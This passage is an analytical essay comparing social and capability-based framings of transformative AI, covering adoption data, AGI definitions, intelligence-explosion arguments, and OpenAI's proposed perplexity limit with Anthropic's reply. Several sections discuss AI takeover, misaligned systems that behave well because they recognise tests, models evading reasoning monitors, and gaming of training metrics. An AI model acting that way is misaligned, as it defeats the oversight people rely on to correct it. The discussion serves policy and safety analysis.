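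Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's environment. A chatbot that can write perfect payment instructions has no power over a bank account until somebody connects it to one. They expect companies to be careful about making such connections because poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and they cite the driverless-car company Cruise, which fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo after losing its licence. But their analysis excludes military AI, and armies may have the strongest reasons to hand over control quickly.

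The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the pace of adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer companies at the same stage, so he suggests ten years as a naive estimate for AI. He adds that AI could shorten this by organising its own adoption.

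Narayanan and Kapoor deny that early growth is strong evidence about diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Alexander still has a point, because capable AI could rewrite a firm's software and train its staff, removing some of the obstacles that slowed electricity. But it could not pass a law or shorten a five-year clinical trial. Ten years would still be a long delay, and what happened during it would depend heavily on institutions.

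The premise is weaker for people who can use a new capability immediately. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An AI company that uses its own models for research hardly has to wait either.

The company's case matters because of recursive self-improvement, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument for slow impacts held even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". That September they repeated the claim, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. By July 2026, the exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the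 framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), also puts more emphasis on how much change AI could bring. They call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to measure both progress towards self-improvement and bottlenecks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This result is evidence about those particular agents, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with better ones.

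So the premise holds for most of the economy, but its main defenders now name a capability that could make it false.

### What AI can do and how much people use it

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems have made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but workplace use of AI in 2026 was much more modest. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

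More companies reported an effect on profit in one survey than reported using AI in the other, but the surveys cover different groups, and the Census Bureau's includes many small firms. Both are also crude measures, since a bakery that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that rebuilds its software with AI.

Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. At that rate, even using AI for a fifth of working hours would raise productivity by only about 5%.

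Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, says people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it can feel otherwise. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections faster. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so each person has to keep deciding whether to use it. If they are right, AI can create a sense of upheaval long before it changes work much, which may help explain why people react to AI before those changes arrive.

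Some of AI's social effects come before the technology. The hiring freezes and data centres of 2025 and 2026 were partly responses to AI that did not exist yet. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that software stocks had plunged, possibly because of predictions about AI, when it was hard to see any effect of AI on the labour market. Other effects do not require AI to reach a new capability threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor mention AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to flattering chatbots). Both surprised most observers and came from systems that few people considered AGI.

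However, early effects often depend on belief in a threshold. Some investors pay for data centres because they expect superintelligence, even if the idea is vague. An observer who ignored forecasts of superintelligence could not explain these investments.

The effects that have come without a threshold are also fairly small so far. AI companions may change many lives, but they have not replaced most workers or threatened human extinction. The evidence shows that social effects can occur without a matching advance in capability, but not that the largest effects will occur without a large one.

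### Altman and Silver on what politics can absorb

Two people can expect equally powerful AI and still predict very different futures. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Despite the black-hole image, he described a fairly reassuring world. People would soon take each new wonder for granted. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before. Society would adapt gradually rather than adopt a new social contract all at once.

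Commentators noticed how reassuring Sam Altman's essay was. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, by a writer who favours faster growth, treats the essay as serious but also as an attempt to persuade, starting with its title. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that things would not be fine by default.

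The election forecaster Nate Silver replied in *The singularity won't be gentle* (2026) that AI would upend politics if it were even half as transformative as Silicon Valley assumes. He noted that technological revolutions on this scale have rarely been smooth, and that many of the workers at risk are educated professionals with unusual political influence. He also thinks technology executives are bad at judging the public. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, he recalled suspecting, after reporting trips to Silicon Valley, that the politics of AI would be complicated.

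Altman's argument depends on new wealth reaching displaced workers soon enough. Growth does not guarantee this, because how the wealth is shared is a political question. England was getting richer in 1830, but farm labourers still burned barns. The calm labour market of 2026 fits Altman's prediction, but it is a weak test because AI has not yet displaced many workers.

Silver is therefore more convincing about what would happen if AI quickly replaced professionals, but he hasn't shown that it will. His concerns have also widened. On 24 November, Silver (2026) wrote that it seemed "insane" for AI companies to race towards superintelligence without a plan they were confident would control it. Better unemployment insurance would not solve that problem.

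### A milestone that nobody can see

Microsoft and OpenAI's business relationship once depended partly on the meaning of "AGI". Their 2019 agreement let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI* (2026), the companies replaced that clause on 27 April with a fixed date in 2032. Altman, who had spent years pursuing AGI, has called it "not a super-useful term".

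*AGI is not a milestone* compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could miss the explosion and because the bomb immediately changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property. They sort its many definitions into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **Impact on the world.** In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a fact about the economy as well as the system, so nobody can check it in a laboratory. By the time AI had spread widely enough to check, the warning would come too late to be useful.
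- **Internal workings.** A system might count as AGI if it truly understands, reasons and learns as people do. Researchers cannot observe these qualities directly, and AI may transform society long before it has all of them.
- **Performance on tests.** This is easy to measure, but developers can build systems that excel at the tests and fail at real work.

"The Social Singularity and the Technological Singularity" illustrates the difficulty of defining AGI with OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025 that some commentators called AGI. A more competent system of the same design could beat any person at chess by downloading a chess program, but it could not learn a new skill from experience without further training. Whether it counted as AGI would depend on which tasks the definition included.

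Amarda Shehu, an AI researcher and chief AI officer at a large American public university, goes further in *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*. She sees AGI as a gradual change in infrastructure that happens as people hand over decisions to systems whose reasoning they can no longer trace, check or override. She suspects people will recognise the change only in retrospect.

Shehu gives the example of email programs, which first filtered out spam, then decided which messages were important, then suggested replies, and now handle whole conversations about scheduling. No single step turned a tool into an agent. The same can happen in a university when staff accept one automated recommendation, then hundreds. When a student appeals against a decision, the university may be able to tell her how accurate the software is on average but not why it decided against her. Shehu calls this loss of the ability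 to check decisions "epistemic drift".

She thinks the variable to watch is "absorption capacity", the rate at which people and institutions can take in new AI while still overseeing it. AI models change within weeks, but universities set budgets once a year and take years to revise courses. By the time an institution has written rules for one model, it may be using another. Her account explains well why declaring that AGI had arrived would do little to help a school or a hospital.

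But the case against AGI does not apply to every capability threshold. Proving a given theorem is a clear threshold, and a computer can often check whether an AI system has met it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warnings of self-improvement. They also plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that shows when agents have crossed thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They call such thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient" for impact, so the thresholds are worth measuring but are not enough to rely on alone.

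Social concepts are no better defined than AGI. Absorption capacity has no unit, and nobody has specified how sudden a social singularity must be. If vagueness ruled out AGI as a basis for planning, it would rule out these concepts too. Planners need measurable signs of both AGI and social change, such as AI success on unfamiliar research tasks and the share of automated decisions that staff overturn.

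### Three conclusions that need different support

People often use the four premises to support three different conclusions: that scenarios should include social dynamics, that social dynamics deserve as much weight as capability, and that social dynamics should come first.

A simple model shows how these differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major advance in AI capability within ten years and, independently, a 50% chance that institutions take up AI quickly. The middle columns give the probability that AI transforms society under three assumptions. The last two show how much learning about capability or uptake would change the forecast.

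| Assumption | Advance, fast uptake | Advance, slow uptake | No advance, fast uptake | No advance, slow uptake | Effect of capability | Effect of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability sweeps obstacles aside | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 70 points | 10 points |
| Transformation usually needs both | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40 points | 40 points |
| Existing AI is often enough | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0% | 25 points | 55 points |

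In the top row, for example, the average probability is 80% with an advance and 10% without one, a difference of 70 points. The numbers are invented, and in reality the two factors affect each other, since better AI may spread faster or provoke more resistance.

**Adding social dynamics** is justified if AI matters for its effects on people and those effects depend on more than capability. This conclusion is modest and well supported. Even in the top row, uptake changes the forecast by 10 points. A scenario that mentions no laws, strikes or delays in adoption omits factors that affect the result.

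**Equal weight** also requires that social effects need not coincide with capability thresholds. But none of the premises is about how much each factor matters, so someone who accepts them all could still hold the position in the top row. Equal weight further requires that institutions would account for about as much of the outcome as capability. The history of electricity supports this for ordinary economic change, but it is much less informative about AI that could improve itself.

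Putting social change first requires all four premises, two of them in a stronger form. Social change would have to matter more than capability, as in the bottom row, and other capability thresholds would have to be as useless for planning as AGI. If one of those thresholds were useful, a government could accept the other premises and still plan around a test for self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for self-improvement, so this conclusion is hard to defend as a general rule. It is more reasonable in fields where slow uptake is already the main obstacle, such as medicine or education.

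### What a forecaster would do differently

A forecaster who took social change seriously would also predict what happens after a capability arrives. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. For medical diagnosis, a forecaster could ask when AI will match specialists on difficult cases, when a regulator will approve a product, how many doctors will use it each week, and when hospitals will change their staffing because of it.

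The type of use also matters. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A forecast of "AI use by doctors" could therefore be correct but of little use for understanding medicine.

Jedlička wants forecasters to model AI's future as a set of branching paths. Ishizaki and Sugiyama model AI reaching a technological singularity through self-improvement, and he criticises them for assuming "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. A forecaster could instead add branches in which workers strike, voters elect an anti-AI government or a rival country speeds up. Jedlička accepts that technical analysis is still useful, because limits on energy and hardware apply on every branch.

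Forecasts of social change would be more relevant than forecasts of technical progress, but probably less accurate. In 2021, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. Forecasters also like narrow questions because the answers are clear. The forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters can easily tell whether a machine has passed, but would struggle to say what would happen to society if it did.

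Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think too much depends on choices that people have not yet made. That is honest, but a government deciding whether to build power stations or train more doctors still has to guess. A set of scenarios with rough probabilities would be more useful to it than no forecast, if the forecaster revised them often.

### What a government would do differently

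Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that governments invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, without waiting for a company to announce AGI. That means helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find and fix weaknesses that cyberattacks could exploit. It also means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These defences would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

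They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. They think nonproliferation would delay the spread of these capabilities by only a few months, because rivals can soon match the best models and developers release capable ones for anyone to download. They accept that this delay could still be valuable if defenders used it well.

A government would also have to help institutions use AI. Shehu describes a public school system that bought AI tools from Google without giving teachers meaningful training, so some teachers treated legitimate computing projects as cheating. Kapoor and colleagues would also reform the institutions themselves. For example, they want governments to ask whether trials could safely become faster if AI finds promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence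 to remove such obstacles and people who want to preserve every existing institution.

Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions. These tend to restrict activity to prevent harms that have not happened yet, burden people not directly responsible for them, and bypass normal lawmaking. A social singularity driven by fear would probably have all three features. In the hypothetical case of the forged memo, governments act by decree against an imagined danger, and most of the companies they stop have nothing to do with it.

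They argue that such measures become more likely when governments fail to prepare. Building resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to work together for years, which they admit the United States does badly. A president can restrict AI companies much more quickly. A country that neglects the slow work may therefore find in a crisis that it can only carry out a sudden halt.

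## The case for keeping capability thresholds at the centre

Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that there is time for years of slow preparation. They want forecasters and governments to watch above all for the point at which AI systems gain certain abilities. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Jedlička in the four months after his paper appeared, so most of the arguments against centring social change come from general defences of attention to capability thresholds.

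### Does expectation follow capability?

Jedlička defines a social singularity by people's expectation of a technological one. Nobody could recognise a social singularity without some idea of what people were expecting, so the social concept cannot replace the technological one.

Expectations also seem to follow what AI can do. Pew found that Americans' concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT launched. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes industry leaders announcing, as AI models were starting to automate research, that the singularity had begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said. Investors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build self-improving AI. If capability drives expectation this closely, a forecaster who tracks capability will anticipate most of the social reactions.

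The argument from the definition proves very little, because Jedlička's definition requires people to believe that a technological singularity is coming, whether or not it is. Similarly, a historian of witch trials has to know what people believed about witches, but does not have to establish whether anyone had magical powers.

The argument from cause and effect is better, but only partly right. Pew's measure has hardly moved since 2023, although AI has improved enormously. Job cuts that employers blamed on AI had almost disappeared by October 2026 without any decline in AI's capabilities.

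Advances in capability also depend on what investors expect. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, a rate that multiplies it by about 90 in three years. Someone has to pay for each larger run before anyone knows what the new model can do, so predicting that this growth will continue also means predicting what investors will believe.

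Jedlička can accept most of this. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he asks people to analyse the two singularities separately, without forgetting the technological one. He also grants that studying the technology can reveal turning points such as self-improving AI. The objection works only against someone who wants to drop the technological singularity altogether.

### Institutions that cannot keep up

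Governments may be too slow to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort should grow at close to the AI rate. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years.

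An invented example shows how late the change would become visible. Suppose that people contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 1, and that each year the human contribution grows by 4% and the AI contribution grows tenfold. The total goes from 101 to 114, then to 208, then to about 1,112. Growth is 13% in the first year, which on its own would look like a good year for science, then 83% in the second and over 400% in the third.

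To show what such speed would do to politics, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In that decade, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course. The danger is that technology speeds up while people think and negotiate no faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

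The same point applies to laws if AI ability follows the singular growth curve, which reaches infinity in year 100. Suppose every AI law takes five years to draft, pass and bring into force. A law drafted in year 50 is written for AI with an ability of 2 and takes effect when the ability is 2.2, so it probably still fits. A law drafted in year 90 is written for an ability of 10 and takes effect when the ability is 20. From year 95 on, there is no point in drafting a law, because it would not take effect before the curve reaches infinity.

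In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published estimates of how far AI had taken over their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the work its model Claude led under human supervision. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help, and EconoTimes reported the results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

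| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

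These are the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic's relies on ratings by its own models. They also don't show how much results vary between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not match its figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

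Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so AI would have to do 90% of the work. This calculation may underestimate the speed-up because it ignores experiments that AI could run but nobody previously had time for. Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and at that pace it would reach 90% before the end of 2027. But the hardest tasks will probably be automated last. According to Axios, people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers.

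So the threat to slow institutions is real and much closer than it was a year ago, but that does not mean governments should leave social questions until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, is the only problem that matters. On that view, misaligned AI would make every other problem irrelevant, and aligned AI would solve them all. They answer that some problems arrive before any superintelligence that could help. For example, a president or an AI company's chief executive might use moderately advanced AI to seize complete control of a country, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance if the same people controlled it.

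Other opportunities close early. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of building superintelligence first. Today, both might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of getting everything, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one of them has built superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to make that agreement. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much.

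MacAskill and Moorhouse want early work on institutions because they expect an intelligence explosion. The speed of such an explosion is a good reason to watch one threshold, the automation of AI research, very closely. It is also a reason to do much of the political work before anyone crosses that threshold.

Governments can act quickly, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident, but Germany already had a plan for phasing out nuclear power. A government that had never thought about AI would have to improvise.

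### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Societies usually recover from upheavals. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 and prosperous a generation later. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody would recover from a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while the system is weak, and that most of those goals would be disastrous for people if the system became strong enough to pursue them freely. They add that developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first AI that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe,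 which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

A small chance of extinction can outweigh a large chance of upheaval. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an upheaval that kills ten million people and a 1% chance that superintelligence kills all 8.3 billion. The expected number of deaths is 3 million from the upheaval and 83 million from superintelligence, not counting future generations. The result depends on the 1% figure. If the chance were one in a million, the expected deaths from superintelligence would be only 8,300. But Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that figure would have to be more than 250 times too high to reverse the comparison.

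Jedlička concedes much of this. He writes that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who lived through it. He adds that people could permanently lose control even if they coexisted peacefully with AI. He also says that his paper does not rule out an attempted AI takeover.

The contrast between recoverable social upheavals and an unrecoverable superintelligence holds for riots and recessions, but less well for the worst upheavals, which could also be permanent. De Garis expected the war he predicted over artilects to kill billions, and a dictatorship with automated police might never fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human seizure of power could come sooner than an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to help people who already have power than to take over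 without them.

To prevent the final mistake, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that halts the race to superintelligence. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If governments adopted such a treaty out of fear within a few months and kept to it, that would be a social singularity on almost any reading of Jedlička. The people who worry most about the technological singularity are therefore hoping for a political response much like a social singularity.

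Yudkowsky and Soares would limit hardware, and would set the limit well short of the danger because nobody knows exactly where it begins. Their proposal is awkward for anyone who relies on capability tests. A capability threshold is most useful when people can cross it, see what happens and step back. Measuring what a system can do may come too late if the first dangerous one leaves no chance to recover, or if it behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests.

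### Thresholds in policies and laws

For less extreme dangers, a practical advantage of capability thresholds is that people can write them into rules. Several AI companies have done this in published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers can test for this by asking novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many succeed in each group.

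Rules based on capability thresholds have already led a company to add safeguards without waiting for an attack. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stricter filters because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons.

Some laws also use thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It is hard to imagine a law triggered by the start of a social singularity, because officials might need months to distinguish one from a scare.

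But a fixed threshold can become outdated. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. If that trend held, a model equally capable to one that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the European threshold.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring the abilities directly is also getting harder. They work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of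 its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR then got much better access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. So even if a capability threshold can be measured inside a company, the public may have to take the measurement on trust.

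Setting the threshold also takes social judgement. The danger of a model explaining how to make a virus depends partly on whether companies that sell DNA check their orders. Testing the model can't determine which risks are "intolerable", because that depends on what a society is willing to accept.

Governments can also write laws with automatic triggers based on social conditions rather than tests of a machine. Unemployment benefits in the United States last longer in states where unemployment passes a set level, and a similar rule could release money for retraining if AI displaced enough workers. Such a rule would not detect a social singularity, which is much harder to define than unemployment.

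### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

The most ambitious recent attempt to agree on a capability threshold came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed that AI companies use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

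L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)/N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expected further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test, but said he did not know what they would be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, which is that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.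 Later limits would follow in the same way.

Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits, to be agreed between companies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These evolving limits would govern how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before each step. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

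Perplexity is an attractive yardstick because prediction can keep improving, whereas models quickly reach full marks on most exams. OpenAI also published its results for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a test set taken from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year. The acceleration may be partly an accident of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains it.

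Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most obvious problem with a limit on loss is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems or writing code that works. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz draws a similar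 lesson from OpenAI's graph, on which GPT-5.2 is hardly better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could, with almost no downside, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite.

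An auditor would notice that, but a milder version might be enough. Suppose a company trains its model to assign a probability of one in a million, instead of one half, to one token in every hundred, perhaps a certain style of punctuation in code. The loss rises by (ln 0.5 − ln 0.000001)/100, or about 0.13. That hides about ten months of progress at the pace of 2026, and would have hidden six years at the pace of the years before.

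Even honest companies would have trouble comparing results. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same page, but one splits it into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. This problem looks much easier to solve than gaming.

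Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make each new model less trustworthy while leaving it just as capable.

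Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, add that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. These methods could leak to a rival, and a company that broke the agreement could very quickly catch up with where it would have been. They still support the limit because it would gain some time and because the industry could improve a bad standard more easily than create one from nothing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much weight to the share of model-building work that AI does and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

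Kaplan wants to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles for legislation that his chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. They include embedding outside evaluators in companies and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. That limit would need a measure of AI-led research that evaluators trusted, and METR's difficulties suggest nobody has one yet.

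Kaplan's criticisms are strong against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. The two scientists agree that companies should share measurements and pace development, and they disagree mostly about what else to measure. It would be harder to agree on where to put the limit, because a company can measure perplexity precisely without knowing what its next model will be able to do. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

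The exchange also makes the choice between the two singularities less clear. A common limit would be a capability threshold, but companies would adopt it because of what they expected from systems they had not yet built. Acting on those expectations would redirect AI without any break in society.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Public attention is limited, and time spent on strikes, schools and job losses might leave less for the danger that superintelligence could kill everyone. Critics of the AI industry usually make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

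The best evidence concerns the critics' version. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its benefits, or described its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination or misinformation. They then said how much various risks concerned them.

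In the experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. The experiments had enough participants that they would probably have detected any large drop in concern about immediate harms. The results are good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that more fear of extinction must mean less concern about biased software.

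But survey respondents can call one risk worrying without worrying less about another, while a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings on superintelligence has ten fewer days for hospitals and schools. The experiments did not test how legislators, editors or research funders divide their time and money, or what years of repeated headlines do. They also did not ask about a social break caused by expecting superintelligence. Someone can therefore accept every result and still think that centring social change would weaken work on dangerous capabilities.

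Policies with the same aim can also crowd each other out. Larsen and colleagues considered whether a limit on perplexity might displace better ways to slow AI. They thought it more likely that the first real standard would make others easier to add, though that is a guess about politics. Company safety frameworks could likewise give legislators either something to build on or an excuse to do nothing.

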